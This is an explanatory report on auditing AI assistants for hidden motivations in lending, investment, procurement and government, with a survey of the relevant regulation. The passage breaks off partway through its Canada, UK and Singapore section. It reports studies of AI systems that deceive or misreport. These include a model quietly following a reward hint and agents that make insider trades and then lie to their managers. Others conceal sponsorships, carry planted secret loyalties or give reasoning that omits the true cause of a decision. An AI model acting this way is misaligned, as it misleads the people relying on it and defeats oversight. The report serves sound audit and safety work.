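# Auditing AI assistants for hidden motivations before use in finance and government

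## What a hidden motivation is and why asking the model is not enough

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue text, and that its developer has trained further to answer requests and carry out tasks. A bank or public body that wants to use an assistant to help decide on loans, benefits or investments needs to know what the assistant's decisions are based on. Auditors look for hidden motivations because the reasons an assistant gives when asked may leave out something that affected its decision.

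A small example comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) contained one line of code that defined a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The model answered 42 and never mentioned the reward. It almost always gave an even number when the prompt included that line, but gave an odd number every time when the line was left out.

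How often even numbers came up depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through the public service that customers use. The result is therefore weak evidence about how Claude behaves in ordinary work. It is still a clear example of an influence that anyone with the right setup can confirm by deleting one line from the prompt, but that someone reading only the answer could not explain. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into text did pick up the reward.

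A hidden motivation is a goal, loyalty or bias that shapes a model's outputs but does not appear in its answers when someone asks about it. The term describes what drives the model's behaviour, and does not imply feelings or an intention to deceive. Omitting the motivation misleads the person relying on the answer, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

### Four kinds, and plain error

Training can give a model a *learned objective* that differs from the one its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could have told from the score which of the two goals the program had learned.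 A lending model would have the same defect if it had learned to reproduce past approvals when the bank wanted it to predict repayment.

A *bias* toward or against a group or product is narrower. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and for selling each of 427 large American stocks, ten times per stock, and scored how one-sided the choices were from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 on the smallest, while GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same on both (0.43 and 0.40). Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies. But the score doesn't show which side the choices favored, so on its own it is evidence of stronger prior views about large companies rather than a preference for buying them. Either would be a problem in an adviser that is supposed to weigh the evidence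 it is given.

A model can also have a *loyalty to a third party*. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one that someone deliberately instilled, that advances a particular actor's interests, and that operators, auditors and users do not know about. The actor might be a state, a company or a single executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts this with loyalties that a developer documents openly, which customers and regulators can at least argue about.

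The best-known example from a released product may not meet the strict definition of a hidden motivation. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok 4 sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, before offering an opinion (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering*, 2025). xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said (reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2025). The company then changed the model's instructions. If xAI's account is right, nobody planted the behavior. But a ministry asking Grok about a contested policy could still have received an answer shaped by Musk's or xAI's views.

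The odd-number case belongs to the last kind, *an eye to how the answer will be graded*. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, meaning that the model represents whatever is scoring it, in training, in a test or in a monitoring system, and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks will score well. The odd-number test comes from *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which followed OpenAI's o3 model through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader scores outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. The late version followed the reward hint more often than the early one, sometimes even after a warning that humans would review its reasoning.

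To measure the tendency more directly, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that graders reward a certain coding style, and the other implied the reverse. The gap between the copies' behaviour showed how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed graders reward. This gap widened over the course of o3's reinforcement learning. In a further test, what the version from late in training had learned about graders strongly affected whether it kept a promise to a supervisor. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the results can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a product. But a model with this disposition would do well in an audit because it was being assessed.

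A hidden motivation differs from plain error. A model that misreads payslips may reject a sound applicant, but mistakes of that sort should also lead it to accept some unsound ones. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a test. The test uses many applications, each prepared in two versions that differ in one detail. Let $D^+$ be the applications that the model accepts with the detail and rejects without it, and $D^-$ the reverse. If the model is merely erratic, the two sets should be about the same size. If $|D^+|$ and $|D^-|$ differ by more than chance allows, the detail is pushing decisions one way. The paper calls this an "unverbalized bias" if the model also cites the detail as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

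A model's ignorance can look like bias under such a test. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found that ChatGPT was systematically more optimistic than the Chinese model DeepSeek about Chinese firms, and less accurate in its forecasts. The gap disappeared when they supplied Chinese news along with the question. ChatGPT's optimism was an undisclosed lean in one direction, but the remedy was better information.

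### Where hidden motivations come from

Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research compares the process to growing something. A very large set of numbers, the *weights*, determines how the model computes its output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output comes closer to example text or earns a higher score. *Fine-tuning* continues this process on a finished model, with a narrower set of examples.

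When the model receives a text, it turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer uses its share of the weights to revise these lists, called *activations*, mixing in information from earlier in the text. The model uses the lists from the last layer to predict which word is likely to come next. It computes new activations for every text, using the same weights from one conversation to the next.

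A flawed reward can train an unwanted motive into a model. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began filling their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, that reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, probably because later training included model-written text containing the creatures. The next model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Finding it took months, even though the goblins were harmless and easy to spot. A reward that slightly favoured one type of borrower would be much harder to notice.

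Unintended patterns in the training data can have a similar effect with no reward involved. Lee and colleagues suspect their models hold firmer views on large companies because more has been written about those companies. The optimism that Cao and colleagues measured tracks gaps in news coverage between countries.

Someone who wants to plant a hidden motivation needs access to the training data or process. Researchers have already built narrow secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Later steps in development may not remove such loyalties, since other experiments have found that hidden behaviours can survive safety training.

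A bank might itself give a model a hidden motivation by fine-tuning it. In an experiment summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues instructed one model to be obsessed with cats and had it produce only sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes became fond of cats too, though the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. It is disputed how general the effect is. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so customers cannot easily tell whether that explanation applies to theirs.

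The last source of hidden motivations is instructions from the firm that deploys the model, which do not change its weights. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a flight-booking agent, with a system prompt that suggested but did not require favouring sponsoring airlines. Offered a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%, but in a related test of disclosure Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. When the sponsor was a predatory lender and the user's question made a loan relevant, GPT-5.1 recommended the lender in 71% of trials. Auditors will find this sort of motive in minutes if they can read the system prompt, but will miss it if they examine only the developer's original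 model.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this reasoning should not count as an explanation without further checks, because it can be coherent and still omit the factor that determined the answer. They estimate that about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers on the technique make central claims that depend on treating the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its decision.

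*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, once without hints and again with various hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it or that the model chose it last time. When a model switched to the hinted option, another model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models most often acknowledged hints that involved cheating, such as a leaked answer key (79.4%), and least often acknowledged hints about a supposed earlier answer of their own (35.5%).

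The final answer, which is often all a user sees, contained much less disclosure. A cruder keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working and 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An organisation that stores only final answers discards most of the disclosures its models produce.

These percentages are uncertain. A different automated method of judging gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8% where an earlier study had found 39%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Barez and colleagues also relay a warning that tests of this type can overstate the problem. Still, under either method, no model in Young's study acknowledged every hint that changed its answer, though the best reached 89.9% under the first and 98.9% under the second.

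Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans, which are more relevant here than exam questions with planted hints. For the loan task, they used 2,500 synthetic applications and varied a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would have looked financially sound to a compliance officer who read it alone.

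The same study gives some reason to think that a model's written reasoning can be informative. Of the combinations of model and factor that it did not flag, 83% were excluded because the model had openly cited the factor. A flag shows that a factor has a systematic influence, but not that the influence is unfair or unlawful. All seven models date from 2025, so their successors may not have the same biases.

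### What a look inside could add

All the experiments on loans, hints and flights are *black-box tests*, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They can be very good at exposing an influence once somebody has thought of it, because a tester can remove the hint or change the religion and see whether the answer changes. But they can miss an influence that nobody thinks to vary, such as a loyalty that operates only when a certain phrase appears.

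A *white-box test* reads or changes the model's activations or weights. Anything in a prompt that affects the answer has to pass through the activations, whether or not the model writes it down, so the activations may hold information that the text lacks.

In an example described by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had also used a sort of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Reading the answer and explanation more carefully would not have revealed this shortcut, because the answer was right and the explanation was consistent. Barez and colleagues class shortcuts of this kind as detectable only by white-box methods.

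Inspecting a model's internals can also miss a hidden loyalty. If the loyalty depends on a trigger phrase that no test includes, the activations may show nothing unusual even though the loyalty is in the weights. A model can also represent something without acting on it. Any model trained on recent news will have some representation of Elon Musk, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* acknowledges that it may be hard to tell a loyalty from ordinary knowledge of a person or company. An auditor who finds such a representation active during a procurement decision still has to show that the decision would have been different without it.

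## Which uses in finance, government and other sectors call for an audit

Looking inside a model takes specialists, time and access to its activations or weights, so an organisation that uses AI in fifty places has to decide which of them deserve the effort. An internal audit is worth most under five conditions:

- The model has discretion. A hidden motivation has little room to act when a fixed rule determines the answer.
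- Errors are hard to see in single outputs, because a tilted answer reads like a sound one.
- One model serves many decisions, so the same tilt recurs in all of them.
- The harm is hard to undo.
- Someone gains from tilting the model.

The most important reasons for an audit are that the assistant uses discretion and that its errors are hard to see. If either is missing, ordinary software tests or an attentive reviewer will be enough and will cost less. An organisation stands to lose more when the assistant makes many decisions and the harm is hard to reverse. If someone would benefit from biased decisions, it is more likely that somebody planted a bias deliberately, and whoever did so can also try to keep it from showing in the tests they expect.

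In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking experiments, when models brought up a sponsored flight that the customer had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. A fact-checker would have passed every response, because the researchers detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers.

A bias that recurs in 100,000 loan decisions does far more damage than one loan officer's prejudice, but an analyst can detect it from statistics on those decisions, without examining the model's internals. When a ministry uses a model to compare four bids for one contract, there are too few decisions to detect a bias this way.

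### Finance

In lending, output checks would probably catch a model that favoured applicants who look likely to buy the bank's own payment insurance. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how AI credit models compare an applicant's income, overdrafts and regular bills with the records of past borrowers whose repayments or defaults the lender knows. The lender can check the model against similar records. If approved applicants who bought the insurance default more often than other approved applicants, the model has probably held them to a lower standard. Repayment records can't show which good borrowers the model turned away, but matched-pair tests, which compare decisions on two cases that differ in one detail, fill part of that gap.

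An assistant that talks to borrowers has more discretion than a scoring model. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) replicated the sponsorship study on twelve models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and ten open-weight models did so in 95.8% of 1,000 trials. These rates are alarming, but they don't call for an internal audit, because the system prompt told the models to promote the lenders and anyone who read ten transcripts would notice the promotion.

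Investment advice has a better claim to one, although some investment biases are easy to find from outside. The balanced-evidence test by Lee and colleagues did not show which side a model favoured. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used the same set-up on five open-weight models and kept the direction:

$$\pi = \frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{N_{\text{buy}} + N_{\text{sell}}}$$

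Here $N_{\text{buy}}$ and $N_{\text{sell}}$ count the model's decisions across all stocks, and a score of 0 means it bought and sold equally often. Llama-4-Scout scored +0.62, so it chose to buy about 81% of the time when the evidence was balanced. Qwen3-8B scored +0.58, while Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-Small-24B scored close to zero. A bank can run this test on any model that answers questions.

The rest of the paper gives a reason for examining a model's internals as well. In each model, Park and colleagues found a single number among the activations that moved the model toward buying or selling when they added a constant to it, with no change to the prompt or the weights. At moderate settings, scores on seven general and financial benchmarks changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so routine performance tests would hardly show the difference.

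Qwen3-8B then did its own research on the earnings calls of 417 companies. Shifting the model from its usual bullish setting to neutral raised the emphasis on bad news by 88% in its search queries, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in its final memos. A portfolio manager who read one of the bullish memos would find a reasonable argument based on real passages, but would have no way of knowing which passages a neutral model would have opened.

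The dial shifts a model's whole outlook and cannot single out one company. The experiment demonstrates control, but it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a bank's adviser. Platforms could conceivably sell this kind of influence, though. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes that they sell advertisers adjustments to a model's activations, priced by strength. This differs greatly from the advertising that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT in January 2026, which *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes as labelled and separate from the model's answer.

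An audit of an AI adviser should therefore look for a bias toward a sponsor's funds. Output checks can catch this bias when the tester supplies balanced evidence, but are more likely to miss it when the model gathers the evidence itself. Even in simple cases, the result depends heavily on how the tester words the request. Maier and colleagues found that first asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across their ten open-weight models. This is useful for customers, but a model that favours sponsors in ordinary conversation would pass a test that always asked for a table.

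Instructions are not a reliable remedy either. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini whose interests to serve, both models recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every condition, frequently more than 90% of the time. This happened even when the models were told to consider only the customer.

If many advisers use the same model, its bias can also reinforce itself. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models tend to favour companies with high public exposure. Investing on those recommendations could make the companies more visible, which could lead models to favour them even more. The paper suggests this loop as a possibility but does not measure it.

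Trading agents act as well as advise. In a classic 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to its manager. Shkolnikov (2026) recounts in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that nothing in the prompt directly told the model to lie. How often the model made the trade depended heavily on whether the system prompt encouraged or discouraged such conduct.

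Later models behave similarly in the same setting. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, all released in 2025 or earlier, under five kinds of pressure and four system prompts that ranged from ethical to ruthless. A single agent made the insider trade in 35.4% of runs, and a team of three agents with separate roles did so in 68.2%. After about 91% of those trades, the agents hid or misrepresented the reason in their report. When the manager then asked directly, they almost always stood by what they had reported.

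The rates varied widely with the circumstances. When the scenario put survival at stake, teams made the trade in 95.6% of runs. Further training on general examples of honesty, none involving trading, cut the share of team runs that ended in sustained deception from 62% to 30%. A second stage of training, in which a model already trained for honesty guided the wording of each model's answers, cut it to 15%. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

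These models' motives are less clear. Shkolnikov put Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B in the same situation, varied whether the manager already knew about the tip, and measured how strongly each model favoured denying it. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know, so the chance to mislead someone contributed to it. But when the question was phrased negatively, the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen. Spelling out the cover story in the prompt raised the preference by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with a prompt that gave only a reason to hide the tip.

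Shkolnikov concludes that experiments of this type do not establish that the goal belongs to the model rather than to the role in the prompt. This distinction matters less for a bank's compliance department than for a theory of deception, because the report is false either way. It does matter for the remedy, because a better prompt may remove a goal that comes from the prompt. Output checks can catch the behaviour if the firm keeps every message the agent received and compares them with the report. They will fail if the reviewer has only the report, or if the agent draws on so much material that nobody can tell which item influenced it.

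In insurance, a model might offer less to claimants who seem unlikely to appeal. Models responded to similar cues in the flight experiments, where they recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to customers whose requests suggested they were well off and 48.6% of the time to those whose requests suggested they were disadvantaged. An insurer can test for this by submitting the same claim in confident and in hesitant wording and comparing the offers. It can also reopen a claim and pay the difference, so output checks will usually be enough.

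Of the financial uses here, anti-money-laundering work has the strongest case for an internal audit. A model that sorts a bank's alerts about suspicious payments might close the ones that involve a particular client. Most alerts turn out to be innocent, so one more closed alert looks normal, and the bank seldom learns what it missed. The bank can test whether the model is lax in general by mixing invented laundering cases in with the real alerts, but these won't involve the protected client unless the tester already suspects that client. The people who would gain from this bias also have money to spend on creating it.

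### Government

Rules usually determine the amount of a welfare benefit, so an agency can calculate it with ordinary software and check the model's answers against the result. The model has more discretion when it flags suspected fraud or weighs a medical statement. It might have learned to flag the people who receive the largest payments rather than those whose claims look false. Caseworkers can test for this by investigating a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which were flagged. The agency needs to do this before launch, because a family that loses its rent money cannot wait for an annual review to correct the mistake.

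Procurement involves few decisions, large sums and an obvious beneficiary. A model could favour bids from its developer's business partners while citing ordinary reasons, such as delivery risk or technical merit, in its written evaluation. Swapping the bidders' names would reveal a preference triggered by a name, but not one triggered by a phrase that the favoured supplier knows to include in its bid. Output checks alone therefore give little protection for large contracts. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule governed how US agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

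In policy analysis and drafting, an audit should look for a political lean or an attachment to a foreign government's version of events. The US government has tested for the second. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

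The underlying rates are lower than the ratio may suggest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese matched misleading party lines. A ministry that tested only in English would have found less than half the rate seen in Chinese. NIST reports that the centre has also agreed to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement.

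American models also have political leanings. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) reports a *Washington Post* analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave a right-leaning argument alone. These results depend on what the analyst treats as neutral, and a two-sided reply may be less accurate when a question has a well-established answer. The same article reports that software companies object to US plans to test purchased models for ideological neutrality, partly because they consider the standard vague.

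A slant in an assistant's direct answers is fairly easy to detect, since anyone can ask the same questions and count how often the answers favour one side. Drafting is harder to check, because an assistant that prepares a briefing also chooses which documents to use and how to describe them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* examines whether models favour information based on its stated source. An analyst could test for this by putting the same paragraph under different letterheads, but detecting a slant in the model's choice of documents would require a much larger test.

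Human reviewers may not catch an assistant's bias. *The Illusion of Choice* tested assistants that retrieve documents before answering, using invented decisions with known right answers. The researchers planted false sources and told the assistants to reframe what they found. Decision accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points among human participants and by up to 28 among AI agents that decided on people's behalf. An auditor could read this manipulation in the documents and the prompt, but an official who signs off a briefing sees neither. A bias in the model's weights could slant the briefing in the same way. An internal audit is worth considering where one assistant drafts for a whole ministry.

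A court's assistant might summarise the state's arguments more fully than the defendant's. Swapping the parties' roles in test cases would expose a general preference for one side. Lawyers on both sides also scrutinise the judgment and can appeal, which is a check on outputs that most public bodies lack. But this check works only if the court also shows them the model's summary. If it doesn't, someone could lose their liberty because of an omitted argument that never comes up on appeal, and the case for an internal audit is much stronger.

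Intelligence analysis meets all five conditions. A hostile state would gain from a model that plays down reports about its troops. Few people read the output, outside critics can't see it because it is secret, and the truth may emerge years later or never. Testers can catch a crude preference by swapping country names in old reports. But they can't easily reproduce the rare situation in which a planted loyalty would be most useful to whoever planted it, so passing output checks is very weak evidence that a model has no such loyalty.

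### Health care, hiring, defence and infrastructure

A clinical assistant might favor one manufacturer's drug. Replacing brand names with generic names shows whether the brand affects the advice, and a hospital can compare prescriptions with treatment guidelines. Where the guidelines give no clear answer, a bias could take years to show up in patients' results, so there is a stronger case for examining the model's internals.

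Hiring tools are easier to test from outside. Rozado (2026) swapped the gender labels on pairs of profiles and found that most models slightly favoured women for promotions, admissions and loans. Detecting this bias did not require white-box access. The same method would detect a hidden preference for graduates of one company's training scheme, if a tester thought to look for it.

The use of AI in defence resembles its use in intelligence analysis, but leaves less time to correct a mistake. A model that ranks threats could underrate those from one country, but only in wartime conditions that no exercise reproduces. Peacetime checks of its output would miss this, and people could die before anyone reviewed a wrong ranking.

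In power grids and water systems, fixed safety limits can block a model's worst commands, which reduces the need for an internal audit. An audit is still needed when a model writes the control software, since a deliberate weakness may sit unused for years. Even a model with no hidden loyalty can follow a stranger's malicious instructions, so auditing for hidden motivations will not remove that danger. NIST found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task.

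### When testing outcomes is enough

Many uses do not justify an internal audit, such as transcribing meetings, translating notes for staff who read both languages, finding a page in a manual, and copying invoice totals that the accounting system then reconciles. The model has little discretion in these tasks, and somebody will notice and correct a mistake.

On a more ambitious view, testing outcomes is enough for consequential uses too. Rejection harms an applicant whatever happened in the model's activations. Outcome tests work on any model, including one whose developer keeps the weights secret, and a board or a judge can understand the results. Tools that examine a model's internals may find a representation that affects no decision. The investment studies support this view up to a point, since Park and colleagues needed only Llama-4-Scout's answers to discover its bias toward buying.

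Checking a model's decisions against their outcomes is enough where an organisation sees many similar cases, soon learns the true outcomes, knows which comparison to make, and has reason to believe the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Consumer lending comes close to meeting these conditions, but lenders have no repayment records for the applicants they rejected. Money-laundering alerts do not meet them because the bank never learns the true outcome of most closed cases. A large procurement does not either, because there may be only one such case. In uses like these last two, an internal audit can add evidence that outcomes will not provide in time.

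Outcome tests can also produce errors. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) notes that no standard framework exists for assessing the biases of language models in finance, so each institution tends to build its own tests. These tests can be badly wrong. Maier and colleagues' first attempt at the flight experiment gave a sponsored-recommendation rate of 4.7%, where the original study implied about 65%. The model they used to judge the answers had used its whole word allowance on reasoning and never gave a verdict, and their software recorded every trial as unclear. They caught the mistake by comparing their result with the published figure. A bank that tests its own adviser has no such figure, but it can first run the test on a model with a known bias and check that the test detects it.

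## What financial and public-sector rules require

None of the main financial or public-sector rules in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Singapore or the European Union requires an organisation to inspect a model's internals before relying on it. They require evidence that the model works (validation), reasons for decisions that affect people, equal treatment, and someone accountable for the result. A bank that commissions such an inspection in 2026 does so by choice, or because it sees no better way to meet one of these general requirements.

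A few provisions come close to requiring audits for hidden motivations. EU law lets authorities demand deep access to a model in some circumstances. Guidance from US bank regulators mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model's design, but it does not cover AI assistants.

### US banks

For fifteen years, American banks checked their models under SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. Validation meant establishing that a model performed as expected for its business purpose. Reviewers examined the model's conceptual soundness (its design, data and assumptions), monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what later happened. The guidance called for reviewers who had no stake in the answer and enough authority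 to get a model changed or rejected. It applied to purchased models as well as a bank's own.

Checking the conceptual soundness of a traditional credit-scoring model came close to inspecting its internals. A reviewer could read the list of variables, ask why postcode was among them, and see how much it affected the score. A language model has no such list, though a reviewer can still change an input slightly and watch the output. The guidance calls this sensitivity analysis, and it is only a black-box test.

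Even the old guidance covered assistants only in part, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. It plausibly covered an assistant that gave a numerical estimate of an applicant's risk of default, but not one that wrote a memo recommending refusal, although a footnote recommended that banks apply a rigorous control process to such tools.

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same basic elements of validation. But it excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore doesn't cover any of the assistants discussed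 so far, all of which are generative and many of which are also agentic.

The guidance is also less strict than its predecessor. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Its only reference to interpretability concerns models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate, for which a bank may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could apply this advice to a neural network that scores card fraud, but it is not obliged to, and the advice does not cover the assistant that writes up the fraud case.

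According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies withdrew older documents at the same time, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law. Neither the 2021 statement nor the new guidance applies when a bank uses an assistant to sort money-laundering alerts, which is where the case for an internal audit is strongest.

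The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that, despite the exclusion, generative and agentic tools remain subject to the risk management and governance that regulators expect of banks in general. Banks have several pages of guidance on validating a statistical model, but until November 2026 these agencies had given them nothing comparable for an assistant that reads the same applicant's bank statements. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the difficult questions themselves.

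The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the term that replaced "artificial intelligence" under an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so it does not limit the framework to future, more powerful technology. The OCC (2026) aims the framework mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out, in uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection.

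Examiners may judge a system's risk by what would happen if it failed and how much authority it has, rather than by how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This approach is sensible for most failures but less so for hidden motivations, because the drafting model could be more worrying if its drafts affect decisions and nobody can see what influenced their content.

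Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability and provenance (where a system came from) among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use. Monitoring may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm, which would include a hidden loyalty that the assistant acts on only when triggered. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. An examiner could ask how a bank knows its assistant has no hidden loyalty, but output testing would be an acceptable answer under the framework.

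### Duties that no exclusion removes

Three older duties apply to American banks whatever technology they use, and they may do more than the model guidance to make hidden motivations a legal problem.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, religion and sex. A lender whose assistant treats applicants differently because of religion cannot defend itself by showing that the assistant never mentioned religion. The religious bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4 should therefore worry a fair-lending officer, even though it favoured minority applicants.

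The same act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The rule's official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is a problem for any bank that copies an assistant's explanation into its letters. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan example, a refusal letter citing the debt-to-income ratio would have been plausible but possibly wrong. This duty comes closer than any other existing duty to requiring evidence of what actually drove a decision. A lender can avoid most of the problem by having a conventional scoring model make the decision and using the assistant only to write the letter.

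The third duty is to oversee suppliers. Guidance from 2023 on third-party relationships, which the OCC still lists on its website, expects a bank to investigate a supplier before signing a contract, negotiate for the information it needs, and keep monitoring the supplier afterwards. The bank keeps its responsibility when it uses an outside developer's model. The April guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods as proprietary, but it still expects banks to understand the design of the vendor models it covers. Neither document requires a developer to let a customer inspect its model, so a bank's rights depend on its contract.

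Supervisors are paying more attention than these texts suggest. In June 2026, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described examiners as questioning banks about their AI without yet prescribing anything. By October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people familiar with the matter who described a stronger effort to contain AI risks. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further in their written guidance. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that their umbrella group has published for examiners.

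### Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will apply its *Guideline E-23* from 1 May 2027. The guideline defines a model as something that processes input data "to generate results", and it explicitly includes AI methods. The results need not be numbers, so an assistant's memo on a loan counts as a result. Institutions must identify the models they obtain from vendors and give each model a risk rating that determines how closely they review it.

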